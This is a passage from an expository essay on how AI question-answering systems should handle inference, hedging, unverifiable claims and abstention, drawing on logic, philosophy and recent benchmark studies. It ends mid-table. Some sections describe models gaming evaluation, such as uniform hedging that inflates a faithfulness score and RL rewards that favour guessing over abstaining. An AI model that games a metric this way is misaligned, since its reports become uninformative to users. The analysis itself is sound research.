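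Absence from a source counts as evidence when the source is complete, as with the Harrow Mill register. In the formal version, the conclusion follows only with the added premise "this list is complete".

Conflicting sources need a separate rule, because in classical logic contradictory premises imply every claim. *Beyond Questions* (2026) instructs its automatic judge to put conflicts in the third class, together with claims that the evidence doesn't settle. This is cautious, but it gives the same label to claims with no evidence and claims with evidence on both sides.

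Ordinary language fits the three labels less neatly, partly because claims can depend on background knowledge. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, describe a New York court decision that cites Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600(2)(a) but doesn't describe the offence. Models often accepted the claim that the case involved leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, which is what that law covers. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words aren't in the decision. But the claim follows once the text of the law is added as a premise, so a better answer would present it as a conclusion and cite both the decision and the law.

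Readers also make default assumptions that the text doesn't state. Havaldar and colleagues give the example "After reading the ARR reviews, Kim had to go stuff himself with cheesecake" (ARR reviews are referees' reports on research papers). Most people would conclude that Kim ate some cheesecake, although the sentence states only that he had to. Adding that the shop was closed would not contradict it.

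Causal claims often go further than the evidence. If a town raised parking fees in May and its shops sold less in June, it doesn't follow that the fees reduced sales. Without a further premise that rules out other causes, this explanation is only a hypothesis. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found a similar unsupported claim when they asked ChatGPT about documents on the proposed US ban of TikTok. ChatGPT presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document didn't mention.

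The formal version also doesn't account for probability, so both the pneumonia diagnosis and a wild guess count as unknown. To keep good inductive conclusions, a system has to accept claims whose probability, given the evidence, is above some threshold, and then small chances of error add up across claims.

### How errors add up

If a conclusion depends on five independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With the three-point penalty for errors used earlier, the threshold for answering is 75%, so this conclusion just passes. A sixth step would lower the figure to 74%, and the system should abstain unless it has reason to think the conclusion is true even if a step fails.

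If a long answer contains twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36% (0.95²⁰). For that chance to reach 95%, each claim would have to be about 99.7% likely to be right.

Real errors are rarely independent. If twenty claims, each 95% likely to be right, all come from one document that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance that they are all right is 95%. If no two claims are ever wrong together, that chance can be zero, because the twenty 5% risks add up to 100%. For five claims, the chance ranges from 75% to 95%, so the 77% calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case.

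An error early in a chain of reasoning can make every later step wrong, whereas an error in a list of separate claims may not affect the others. *Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an arithmetic problem in which 30 bees leave, 15 return and another 60 leave. One solution omitted the 15 that returned and concluded that 90 bees were still out, when the correct number is 75. The paper's method compares the steps of several solutions and rechecks the ones that disagree. It raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy only from 72.1%, the result of taking the most common final answer, to 72.7%.

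A model can also get a premise right and then fail to use it. Zhang and Lu asked Qwen3.5-9B about the starting state of 160 scenes, and it answered correctly for 100. When they asked for the result of a series of changes, it failed on 50 of those 100. Including the starting state in the prompt fixed all 50. A larger version of the model failed on 11 of 96. Checking the premises one by one would not have revealed these failures.

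### The lottery and the preface

The lottery paradox shows why a set of acceptable claims may not be acceptable as a whole. In 1961 Henry Kyburg described a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which wins. Suppose it is rational to accept any claim that is more than 99% likely. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it is rational to accept, of each ticket, that it will lose. If it is also rational to combine accepted claims, it is rational to accept that every ticket will lose, although one is certain to win. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises for any threshold below 100% if the lottery is big enough.

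*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a similar problem in books. An author who has checked every statement in a new book has good reason to believe each one. But if the author's earlier books contained errors despite the same care, the author also has good reason to believe that at least one statement in the new book is false. These beliefs can't all be true. If the book has 300 independent statements, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that it contains no error is about 5%.

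Kyburg's own reply was to give up the rule that accepted claims can always be combined. A person may then rationally hold a set of beliefs that can't all be true. The drawback is that much useful reasoning combines claims, as in the Kinshasa example. Combining two well-supported claims is usually harmless, but combining a thousand is not, so this reply works best if people keep track of how far the probability falls as they combine claims.

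Others deny that high probability is enough to accept a claim. Somebody with a lottery ticket knows that it will very probably lose, but doesn't know that it will lose. This seems right about lotteries, but it helps less with the preface paradox, where the author has specific evidence for each statement rather than just favourable odds.

A more radical reply is to drop all-or-nothing acceptance and keep only probabilities. One can consistently give each lottery ticket a 99.9% chance of losing and give no chance to all of them losing. But people often need a plain statement to act on, and a system still has to decide which statements to make. Jacquette, in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, notes that philosophers often treat the beliefs of the preface's author as inconsistent but rational. He instead indexes the author's two claims so that they no longer contradict each other.

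A system that releases claims one at a time is in much the same position as Makinson's author. It can reasonably release twenty claims that are each 95% likely, but it shouldn't describe the whole answer as verified. Reusing accepted claims as premises is riskier. If a system stores "this ticket will lose" as a plain fact for every ticket in a lottery and then reasons from those entries, it will conclude that nobody wins. It should either carry the probabilities forward or, as PAGR does, keep merely probable claims out of its premises.

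### Telling stated content from implied content

Havaldar and colleagues tested whether models could label statements about short texts as explicit, implied, neutral or contradicted. Six large models from 2023 and 2024 got 69% to 77% right overall. Five did worse on the implied statements, and GPT-4o got only 61% of those right. T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, reached 92% overall and 88.5% on implied statements after training on the task. Models can therefore learn the distinction, at least for brief social scenes. Current models would probably do better than the six tested, even without special training.

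People and models don't always agree on whether a text states something or only implies it. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, had people and two older models label statements drawn from 30 sentences as factual, deducible or wrong. Most people agreed with the model's label on 56% to 75% of statements, depending on the model and the set of sentences. For sentences about social situations, Mistral Large 2 labelled 9.9% of the statements deducible when people considered them factual, and 2.8% factual when people considered them deducible. People seemed more willing than the model to treat rewording as stated content. For shorter, more factual sentences, though, the figures were 2.5% and 3.0%, so this may not be a general tendency.

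Automatic judges usually have an easier task, because they only decide whether a text states or implies a claim, but they still make many errors. Demir and Canbaz gave seven models the full text of court decisions and 3,396 claims, most of them altered to be false or unsupported. On average, the models accepted 15.4% of the claims absent from the text but only 4.3% of those it contradicted. Much of this gap is due to Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted 49% of the absent claims. The other six accepted an average of 9.9% of the absent claims and 4.3% of the contradicted ones. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted under 4% of each kind, but it had also helped to build the dataset.

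*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims that people had labelled. When given the source document, the judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) between 0.775 and 0.795. They wrongly flagged 15% of the supported claims, which implies they missed between a quarter and a third of the unsupported ones. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a human expert and a model judge disagreed most about whether evidence contradicted a claim or didn't mention it.

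Models can also fail to draw a conclusion that the evidence supports. In *EarlyDx* (2026), models had to list the diagnoses that hospital notes supported. The notes never named 57% of these diagnoses. Without training on the task, models found 37% to 65% of the named diagnoses. General-purpose models found only 9% to 31% of the unnamed ones, and medical models 3% to 6%. A clinician found both kinds about equally often. The test probably overstates how much inference was needed, because it counted a diagnosis as unnamed unless every main word of its title appeared in the notes, even if the notes gave its abbreviation.

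### Inferences presented as sourced statements

Studies of citations give a rough idea of how often models present their own inferences as if a source had stated them. These studies usually count all unsupported details together, so the rate for inferences alone is lower than the reported rate.

*Verifiable by Construction* asked 14 models to answer clinical questions and back each claim with an exact quotation from medical guidelines. Depending on the model, the quotations fully supported 34% to 79% of the claims they accompanied. Claude Opus 5 gave accurate quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but these fully supported only 37.1% of all its claims. For instance, it advised starting low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation" to prevent pre-eclampsia, and cited a sentence that recommends the aspirin but gives no starting time.

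Most of the missing support was in the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read. When another model searched those sections for it, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. The main problem was therefore incomplete quotation, not unsupported inference. Across all 14 models, about 6% of the claims with quotations overstated the guideline's recommendation or applied it to too many patients. Only 12 of roughly 7,000 presented an association as a cause, perhaps because guidelines word such findings carefully.

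A correct answer can be poorly supported by the source it cites. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) examined correct answers that came with accurate quotations from public records. The cited records established the answer in 65% of cases for a Gemini model, about 30% for Gemma 4 and a Mistral model, and 3% for a Llama model. One answer claimed that no funding round was being prepared but cited a sentence about the previous year's accounts.

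Models also tend to cite the last premise and leave out the earlier ones. Buchmann and Gurevych measured how much of the necessary evidence models cited when they answered correctly. GPT-5.2 cited all of it when one document was enough, but 87% of it when the answer required a chain of two to four facts. For most models, the share fell for documents further back in the chain. A reader of the answer about the coup might then see only the report from Kinshasa and think it had stated the conclusion.

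Hagar and colleagues found at least one unsupported statement in 12 of 40 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM in mid-2025. This 30% rate is a rough estimate, because only one person labelled the answers and all of them concerned the TikTok ban. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they added their own interpretation, such as who a document was written for, or presented a senator's opinion as fact. Attributing the opinion to the senator would have fixed that error without new evidence.

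## Hypotheses and hedged answers

"Falling wool prices may have closed Harrow Mill" and "The mill closed in 1931, I think" both sound tentative, but for different reasons. The first is a hypothesis, an explanation that is consistent with the evidence but untested. The second is a hedged answer, a factual claim that the model recalls with limited confidence. Yona and colleagues merge the two when they call an error with a suitable hedge "a hypothesis offered for consideration". But a wrong date is still an error when hedged, and it doesn't offer an explanation to test. A reader can settle the question by looking up the date.

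### Rivals and a test

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the reasoning that produces hypotheses "abduction". In lectures at Harvard in 1903, he described it roughly as follows. Somebody observes a surprising fact. If a certain explanation were true, the fact would be unsurprising. So there is reason to suspect that the explanation is true.

Reason to suspect an explanation is much weaker than reason to believe it, because several explanations can fit the same fact. A fall in wool prices would explain why Harrow Mill lost its workers, but so would a fire, a foreclosure by the owner's bank, or a purchase by a rival firm that wanted to shut the mill. In Peirce's later work, abduction is only the first step of an inquiry, followed by working out what each explanation predicts and checking those predictions. Low prices should show up as shrinking revenue in the mill's accounts,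 and a fire as an insurance claim.

A model that offers a hypothesis should name the serious rivals and some evidence that would tell them apart. The hedged answer "Possibly because of falling wool prices" does neither. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1989 that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot. Naming the rivals helps with this problem because a reader who sees them can notice that an explanation is missing.

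### What a speaker commits to

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that a single rule governs assertion, which is to assert something only if you know it. Part of his evidence is that people challenge a plain statement by asking "How do you know?", and that it sounds odd to say "The mill closed in 1931, but I don't know that it did." He also argues that before a lottery result is announced, it seems wrong to tell a friend flatly that her ticket has lost, although it almost certainly has. Williamson's rule forbids that statement, which the threshold rule for answering would allow. Other philosophers find his rule too strict. Jennifer Lackey, for example, requires only that the statement be reasonable to believe.

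Philosophers had mostly studied unqualified statements before *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) examined how a hedge changes a speaker's commitment. On Williamson's view, a plain statement presents the speaker as knowing, and a hedge withdraws that claim to knowledge. "The mill closed in 1931, I think, but I don't know that it did" sounds natural. But someone who picked the year at random and then said "I think it was 1931" would still mislead the listener, even if the year was right. A hedged answer should show how much doubt the speaker has and, if possible, why. The reason matters because "It depends which film you mean" and "I don't remember the date well" call for different responses from the reader.

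None of this applies to a hypothesis, because people can propose one without believing it. Peirce recommended testing some improbable guesses early if they were easy to test. A historian might suggest a fire first because the insurance records are easy to check, even though she thinks a fire is unlikely. If she said "I think it was a fire", she would misrepresent her opinion.

### When a hedged answer is worth giving

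The earlier decision rule had two actions, answering and abstaining. Hedging adds a third. Suppose a plain answer earns 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong, a hedged answer earns 0.6 or loses 0.8, and abstaining earns 0. These payoffs are only illustrative. They assume that a reader gets less use from a right answer with a hedge, and comes to less harm from a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the averages are

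plain: *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

hedged: 0.6*p* − 0.8(1 − *p*) = 1.4*p* − 0.8.

Hedging beats abstaining when 1.4*p* − 0.8 > 0, which means *p* is above 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. A plain answer beats a hedged one when 4*p* − 3 > 1.4*p* − 0.8, which means *p* is above 2.2/2.6, or about 0.85. Hedging is best between those limits.

| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | Abstaining | Best action |
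|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0 | abstain |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.04 | 0 | hedge |
| 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0 | hedge |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0 | hedge |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0 | answer plainly |

The old threshold of 0.75 lies inside the band, so hedged answers replace some abstentions and some plain answers. In the table of ten drafted answers, the system with graded confidence released five answers at 0.80, four of them right, and earned 1 point. If it had hedged those five, it would have earned 4 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 1.6 points.

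Hedging is the best action in some band of probabilities only if it reduces the harm of an error by a larger percentage than it reduces the value of a right answer. Here it reduces the harm by 73% and the value by 40%. If a hedged error lost 1.8 points or more, hedging would reduce the harm by 40% or less and would never be the best action.

These limits don't fit hypotheses, because a system can test a hypothesis before asserting it, as in the earlier archive example. A wool-price explanation that is 30% likely would lose 0.38 points on average as a hedged answer. If a search with a 0.1-point penalty could settle it first, it would instead earn an average of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points. A hypothesis can be worth raising at a probability far below the limit for a hedged answer if someone can test it for a small penalty.

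### Measuring whether hedges match the model's doubt

Faithful uncertainty means hedging each claim to the degree that the model itself is uncertain of it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave the idea a formula. For a response with *n* assertions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |dec(*A*ᵢ) − conf(*A*ᵢ)|.

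The confidence, conf, is the share of new answers that don't contradict the assertion when the question is asked again, 20 times in the experiments. The decisiveness, dec, is the probability that a reader would assign to the assertion being true, judging only by its wording. A language model estimates this probability.

In the earlier example about the cancer drug sotorasib, the model named KRAS G12C in six of ten answers and something else in four, so its confidence in KRAS G12C is 0.6. If it states that answer plainly, decisiveness is about 1 and faithfulness is 0.6. If it writes "likely KRAS G12C" and readers take "likely" to mean 65%, faithfulness is 0.95.

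A model that is usually confident could get a high plain average of these scores without ever hedging. The summary measure, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), therefore sorts the answers into ten bands by confidence, averages the scores within each band, and gives every band equal weight. A perfect score is 1, and a model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its score in each band equals its confidence there, and those confidences average 0.5.

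In 2026 Yona and colleagues put the cMFG of current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, and described 0.5 as the score for wording that doesn't depend on confidence. A model that never hedges does score 0.5, but one that always hedges can score higher. Suppose a model adds "it's possible" to every answer, and readers take this to mean 50%. The gap between 0.5 and the model's confidence averages 0.25 over the ten bands, so its cMFG is 0.75. This is above the typical range, even though the wording gives readers no way to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. Yona and colleagues reject uniform hedging as uninformative, but cMFG doesn't reliably penalise it, so the score needs to be reported with another measure, such as the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

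In the 2024 experiments, none of the five GPT and Gemini models hedged with an ordinary prompt, and cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. The best result came from telling the models to hedge when uncertain, which raised Gemini Ultra to 0.70 on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure people and works. Even then, Gemini Ultra's hedging correlated only weakly with its uncertainty, because it hedged some answers it was confident in and stated some uncertain ones without hedging. The scores exclude questions the models declined to answer, so they don't penalize a model for abstaining too often. The instruction to hedge raised the share of declined questions from about 1% to 10%.

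### Prompting for better hedges

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets ranging from trivia to mathematics. Average cMFG was 0.36 to 0.54 without any instruction about uncertainty, and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions for each dataset. They also found that the 2024 method of scoring decisiveness had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's ratings of the same hedges. Their own method reached 0.67, which still leaves a good deal of error in the scores.

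Their remedy, also called MetaFaith, needs no training. A strong language model writes a system message that describes the model under test as highly aware of how certain it is, and gives examples of hedging language. To find out which part helps, Liu and colleagues also tried messages with only the examples. The table gives cMFG on PopQA, as a range where results differed between the two models used to write the messages.

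| Model | Simple instruction | Examples of hedges only | Full MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples alone produced roughly half to three-quarters of the gain. The description of self-awareness, which Liu and colleagues conclude is crucial, added 0.03 to 0.07. But always answering "it's possible" would score 0.75, and no score in the table is higher, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models learned to hedge the right answers or just hedged more. Other evidence is more favourable. Accuracy stayed about the same, and human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time.

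Matching hedges to the model's own doubt is also a different goal from matching confidence to accuracy. Across datasets, cMFG was mostly weakly related to calibration error. Two methods meant to improve calibration lowered cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.29, though scores that low are hard to interpret. If the answers cover all ten bands, even the most misleading wording possible, which states doubtful answers flatly and rules out confident ones, should score about 0.25.

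### Training a model to hedge

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained a model to hedge its own answers. They sampled ten of its answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how often each answer agreed with the other nine. They then chose a hedge from a table based on research into how people understand hedges: "possible" for a confidence of 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70, "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90, and "certain" above that. Another model rewrote each answer to include its hedge, and they trained the original model on the rewritten answers. The method doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

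The cMFG of three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters rose from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79. One of these, OLMo2 13B, scored 0.78 on PopQA and almost as well on two datasets it wasn't trained on. Its hedges seem to follow its confidence, since the same mix of hedges assigned at random would have scored about 0.63, taking each hedge at the midpoint of its range.

However, the trained model described its own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible" in more than half of its responses on PopQA. One sampled response was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." The formula counts this as faithful because few of the other samples named Michell, but a reader would assume that the model had evidence against him, when it was only guessing. Under the payoffs above, the model should have abstained on all such questions, or said that it didn't know and listed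 a few candidates, so it needs a rule for abstention as well as faithful hedging.

The same wording affects the accuracy figures. OLMo2's accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, but Eikema and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer anywhere. "It is impossible that Woody Allen was the director" would count as right if the reference answer was Woody Allen. The figure shows that training left the model's underlying answers mostly intact, as they intended, but not how often a reader would come away with the right answer.

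The correct hedge depends on what the model knows. Training, unlike prompting, can change that, so labels made beforehand may go out of date. Eikema and colleagues reduced this problem by training on the model's own samples, and its distribution of answers shifted little. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues add that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. It could then score well without drawing on its own uncertainty, and would hedge needlessly on the rare facts it knows.

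### Is a hedged error still a hallucination?

Yona and colleagues propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. A model that is 60% sure of each answer in a large set, and gets about 60% of them right, could then give every answer with a hedge. Its errors would not count as hallucinations, and it would still provide the correct answers that would have been lost if it had abstained.

A false answer can still mislead when it is hedged. People may act on it if they have nothing better, and somebody who copies the date into a report may leave out "I think". The payoffs therefore subtract 0.8 points for a hedged error, but that number is a guess. The right penalty depends on how readers respond to hedges, and if it is above 1.8 points, there is no case for hedging. The new definition also lets a developer reduce its hallucination rate just by adding hedges. To prevent that, a test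 should report separate error rates for plain and hedged answers, along with the share of answers that are hedged.

Errors that a model repeats every time are a harder problem. Eikema and colleagues' procedure would teach the model to write "It is certain that" before such an error. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and leave them to efforts to give models more knowledge. They accept this limit in exchange for an achievable goal. A model can match its wording to its own consistency using only information inside the system. To match its wording to the truth, it would have to recognise its errors, which may not be fully possible.

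That is a good argument for faithful uncertainty as a research goal, but hedges should reflect the chance that the answer is true, which is *p* in the decision rule, rather than the model's consistency. If answers with 60% agreement are right only 40% of the time, "likely" matches the model's consistency but misleads the reader, and the system should abstain because 0.40 is below 0.57. A developer can correct this by recalibrating, as with numerical confidence, and choosing the words to match. Eikema and colleagues object that this requires answers labeled right or wrong and may override the model's own confidence. But someone deciding whether to rely on an answer mainly needs to know how likely it is to be true, so consistency is useful to them only as far as it predicts truth.

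Companies may also resist hedging because users like decisive answers. Yona and colleagues respond that a hedge can apply to one date or one line of code without making the whole answer sound timid.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that describe how their models should behave, including when they are unsure. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, lists "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours. The first Model Spec ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

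The payoffs in the example, from +1 down to −3, follow the same order. But the order alone doesn't determine when to hedge. If a hedged error lost 2 points instead of 0.8, the ranking would be unchanged, yet hedging would never be the best action. A developer who wants consistent behaviour also has to decide how much worse each outcome is than the one ranked above it.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new version drops much of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found it similar to the previous version in philosophy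 and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Whether to hedge an answer that is 60% likely to be right is one such case.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. It allows Claude to decline a question openly but discourages deliberate vagueness. Uniform hedging can be a form of this vagueness, since a model can add "possibly" to every answer to avoid committing itself to any of them.

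The documents seem closer on uncertainty than that contrast suggests, though their wording points to slightly different standards. A model can be truthful about its uncertainty and still be wrong every time its confidence is high, which is impossible for a calibrated model. Both documents describe aims that the models may not meet. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

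## Unverifiable claims and unanswerable questions

People call a claim "unverifiable" in four different situations:

- Nobody has checked it yet. "Harrow Mill employed 340 people in 1920" stays unchecked until somebody looks in an archive.
- The evidence in hand doesn't settle it. The newspaper and the register don't show whether falling wool prices closed the mill, but its accounts might.
- Nobody can check it in practice. The owner told no one that he wanted to sell, and he left no papers.
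- Nobody could check it even in principle. Bertrand Russell imagined that the world began five minutes ago, complete with records and false memories of an earlier past. Everything we observe would be the same either way.

The philosopher A. J. Ayer distinguished verifiability in practice from verifiability in principle in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). His example of a claim verifiable only in principle was that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could then take anyone there to look, but he knew what observation would decide the matter, and a Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959. Ayer also argued that a claim has no factual meaning if no possible observation bears on it, unless it is true by definition. Few philosophers now accept this view, but a question-answering system can use his distinction without it.

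Only the last two situations make a claim unverifiable, meaning here that no evidence the system could obtain would support or refute it. A practical limit can disappear, as it did for the moon. A system should therefore state why nobody can check a claim ("the owner left no papers"), so that a reader who has one of the owner's letters can object.

*LLMpedia* shows the problem with also calling claims "unverifiable" when the available evidence doesn't settle them. GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and another model compared claims from a sample of them with Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia had an article on the subject, the second model marked 68.4% of the claims as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as unverifiable. But "unverifiable" meant only that the Wikipedia article neither supported nor refuted the claim. For 1,000 subjects with heavily edited Wikipedia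 articles, the unverifiable share was 13.3% when the model used Wikipedia and 23.0% when it used other websites.

Claims labelled unverifiable may be false, so the paper's conclusion that the model's problem is unverifiability rather than falsehood doesn't follow. If a model invents a school prize for a minor painter, Wikipedia is unlikely to contain a sentence that rules the prize out, so the judge will label the invention unverifiable. Even if all the judge's other verdicts are right, the share of false claims could be anywhere from 1.2% to about 32%. A system that used the label this way would also discourage readers from looking up claims they could easily check.

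### When silence counts against a claim

The judge in LLMpedia followed the same rule as Zhang and Lu: evidence could refute a claim only by being incompatible with it, not by failing to mention it. A program enforced the rule by changing a "refuted" verdict whenever the judge's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

The rule suits encyclopedia articles, which leave out most facts about their subjects, but not complete lists. Silence counts against a claim to the extent that the source would have mentioned the claim if it were true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a man called John Hale worked at Harrow Mill in January 1931, and that the register lists 97 of every 100 people who did. If his name is missing, the probability that he worked there falls to

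(0.5 × 0.03) / (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.03.

If a newspaper named only 2 of every 100 workers, his absence from it would lower the probability only from 50% to 49.5%.

Many sources fall between these extremes. A newspaper report of the closure would very probably have mentioned a fire, so the lack of any mention is good evidence against one. If the report also doesn't mention a fall in wool prices, that is weak evidence against one, because a short report could easily leave it out. LLMpedia's rule would label both claims "insufficient". For the same reason, a system that reports "I found no record of him" should say where it looked, because the statement means little after one web search but a lot after a search of the full payroll.

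### Questions with no direct answer

A question is unanswerable if no direct answer to it would be justified. The best reply may still contain only claims that anyone can check. For example, no number correctly answers "How many eggs do tigers lay?", but a model can reply with the supported fact that tigers give birth to live cubs. A model can also add an unverifiable claim when it answers an ordinary question, such as by saying what a mill's owner secretly wished when asked only when the mill closed.

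*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six kinds of question that call for abstention. It defines abstention broadly, to include corrections, requests for clarification and partial answers.

| Kind of question | Example | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | What did Shakespeare do between 1585 and 1592? | Explain that almost no records survive, and label any theory as a hypothesis |
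| False premise | When did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity? | Correct the premise: he won the 1921 prize, chiefly for explaining the photoelectric effect |
| Missing context | The vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kg. How much do I give my dog? | Explain that the dose depends on the dog's weight, and ask for it |
| Unclear intent | When did the war end? | Ask which war |
| Subjective | Is Rome a better city than Paris? | Compare the two, and ask what matters to the user |
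| Stale | Who is the prime minister of Japan? | Search, or give the last known name with its date |

There is a better reply than "I don't know" to each of these. Even when the answer is unknown, "nobody knows" is more useful, because the user then knows to stop looking. But that is a claim about human knowledge, and it needs evidence. A model shouldn't answer "nobody knows" merely because it can't recall the answer.

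When context is missing, a model can often work out part of the answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) uses a question about a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The question leaves out the initial rate. The last 20 minutes cost $4, so the total is $4 plus 16 times the initial rate. A model can give that formula and ask for the rate.

When a question's intent is unclear, the best reply depends on how likely each reading is. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives "When did the war end?" as an example of an ambiguous question. If the conversation has been about Hitler, a model can answer 1945 and mention that it means the Second World War in Europe. Without such a clue, it should ask which war the user means.

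Some questions fit none of the six kinds. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) study questions that break a formal rule, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°. The cotangent is the cosine divided by the sine, and the sine of −540° is zero, so the value is undefined. A model can prove that such a question has no answer, and it should give the proof.

### False premises

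Philosophers disagree about whether a statement with a false premise is itself false. In "On Denoting" (1905), Russell analysed "The present king of France is bald" as three claims: France has a king, it has only one, and he is bald. The first is false, so the whole statement is false. P. F. Strawson replied in "On Referring" (1950) that somebody who uses this sentence presupposes that France has a king but doesn't assert it. In his view, the statement is neither true nor false because there is no king.

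Suppose a user asks a model whether the present king of France is bald. On Russell's analysis, the statement that he is bald is false, so "no" is defensible, but the user would probably conclude that the king has hair. On Strawson's analysis, neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. Both accounts support the reply "France has no king".

The dispute matters more for labelling claims. A checker who follows Russell can split the sentence and mark its first part as contradicted, which shows what needs correcting. A checker who follows Strawson needs an extra label for claims that are neither true nor false. Russell's approach is more practical for judging atomic claims, though Strawson's better explains why a plain "no" is a bad answer.

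A model should also check a premise before correcting it. If a user asks about a prime minister who took office after the model's training ended, a true premise can look false, and the correction would be a hallucination.

Recent models still accept many false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results published by Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected them 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. These rates don't measure how often the models rejected true premises.

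### AbstentionBench and later models

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. For three sets of maths and science problems, Kirichenko and colleagues made the unanswerable versions by deleting everything before the final question. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so their results apply to models from 2024 and early 2025.

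The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version.

Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science. The figure comes from only two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B. But the researchers compared each with the ordinary chat model it was built from, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain the drop.

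A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so the judge may have been less accurate on replies from reasoning models. Random errors would be unlikely to produce a consistent drop, but a bias against one style of reply could.

Later work strengthens this finding. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters. Overall, the reasoning versions had a larger gap between their accuracy on answerable questions and their lower rate of abstention.

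Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open model, through its stages of training and found that abstention got worse after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The likely cause is the reward. When every training problem has an answer and only right answers are rewarded, guessing is more likely to earn a reward than abstaining. Tests scored by accuracy alone favor guessing in the same way. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward from everything else in that stage.

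Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested three models from late 2025 on one AbstentionBench dataset of each kind. The table gives each model's recall.

| Kind of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
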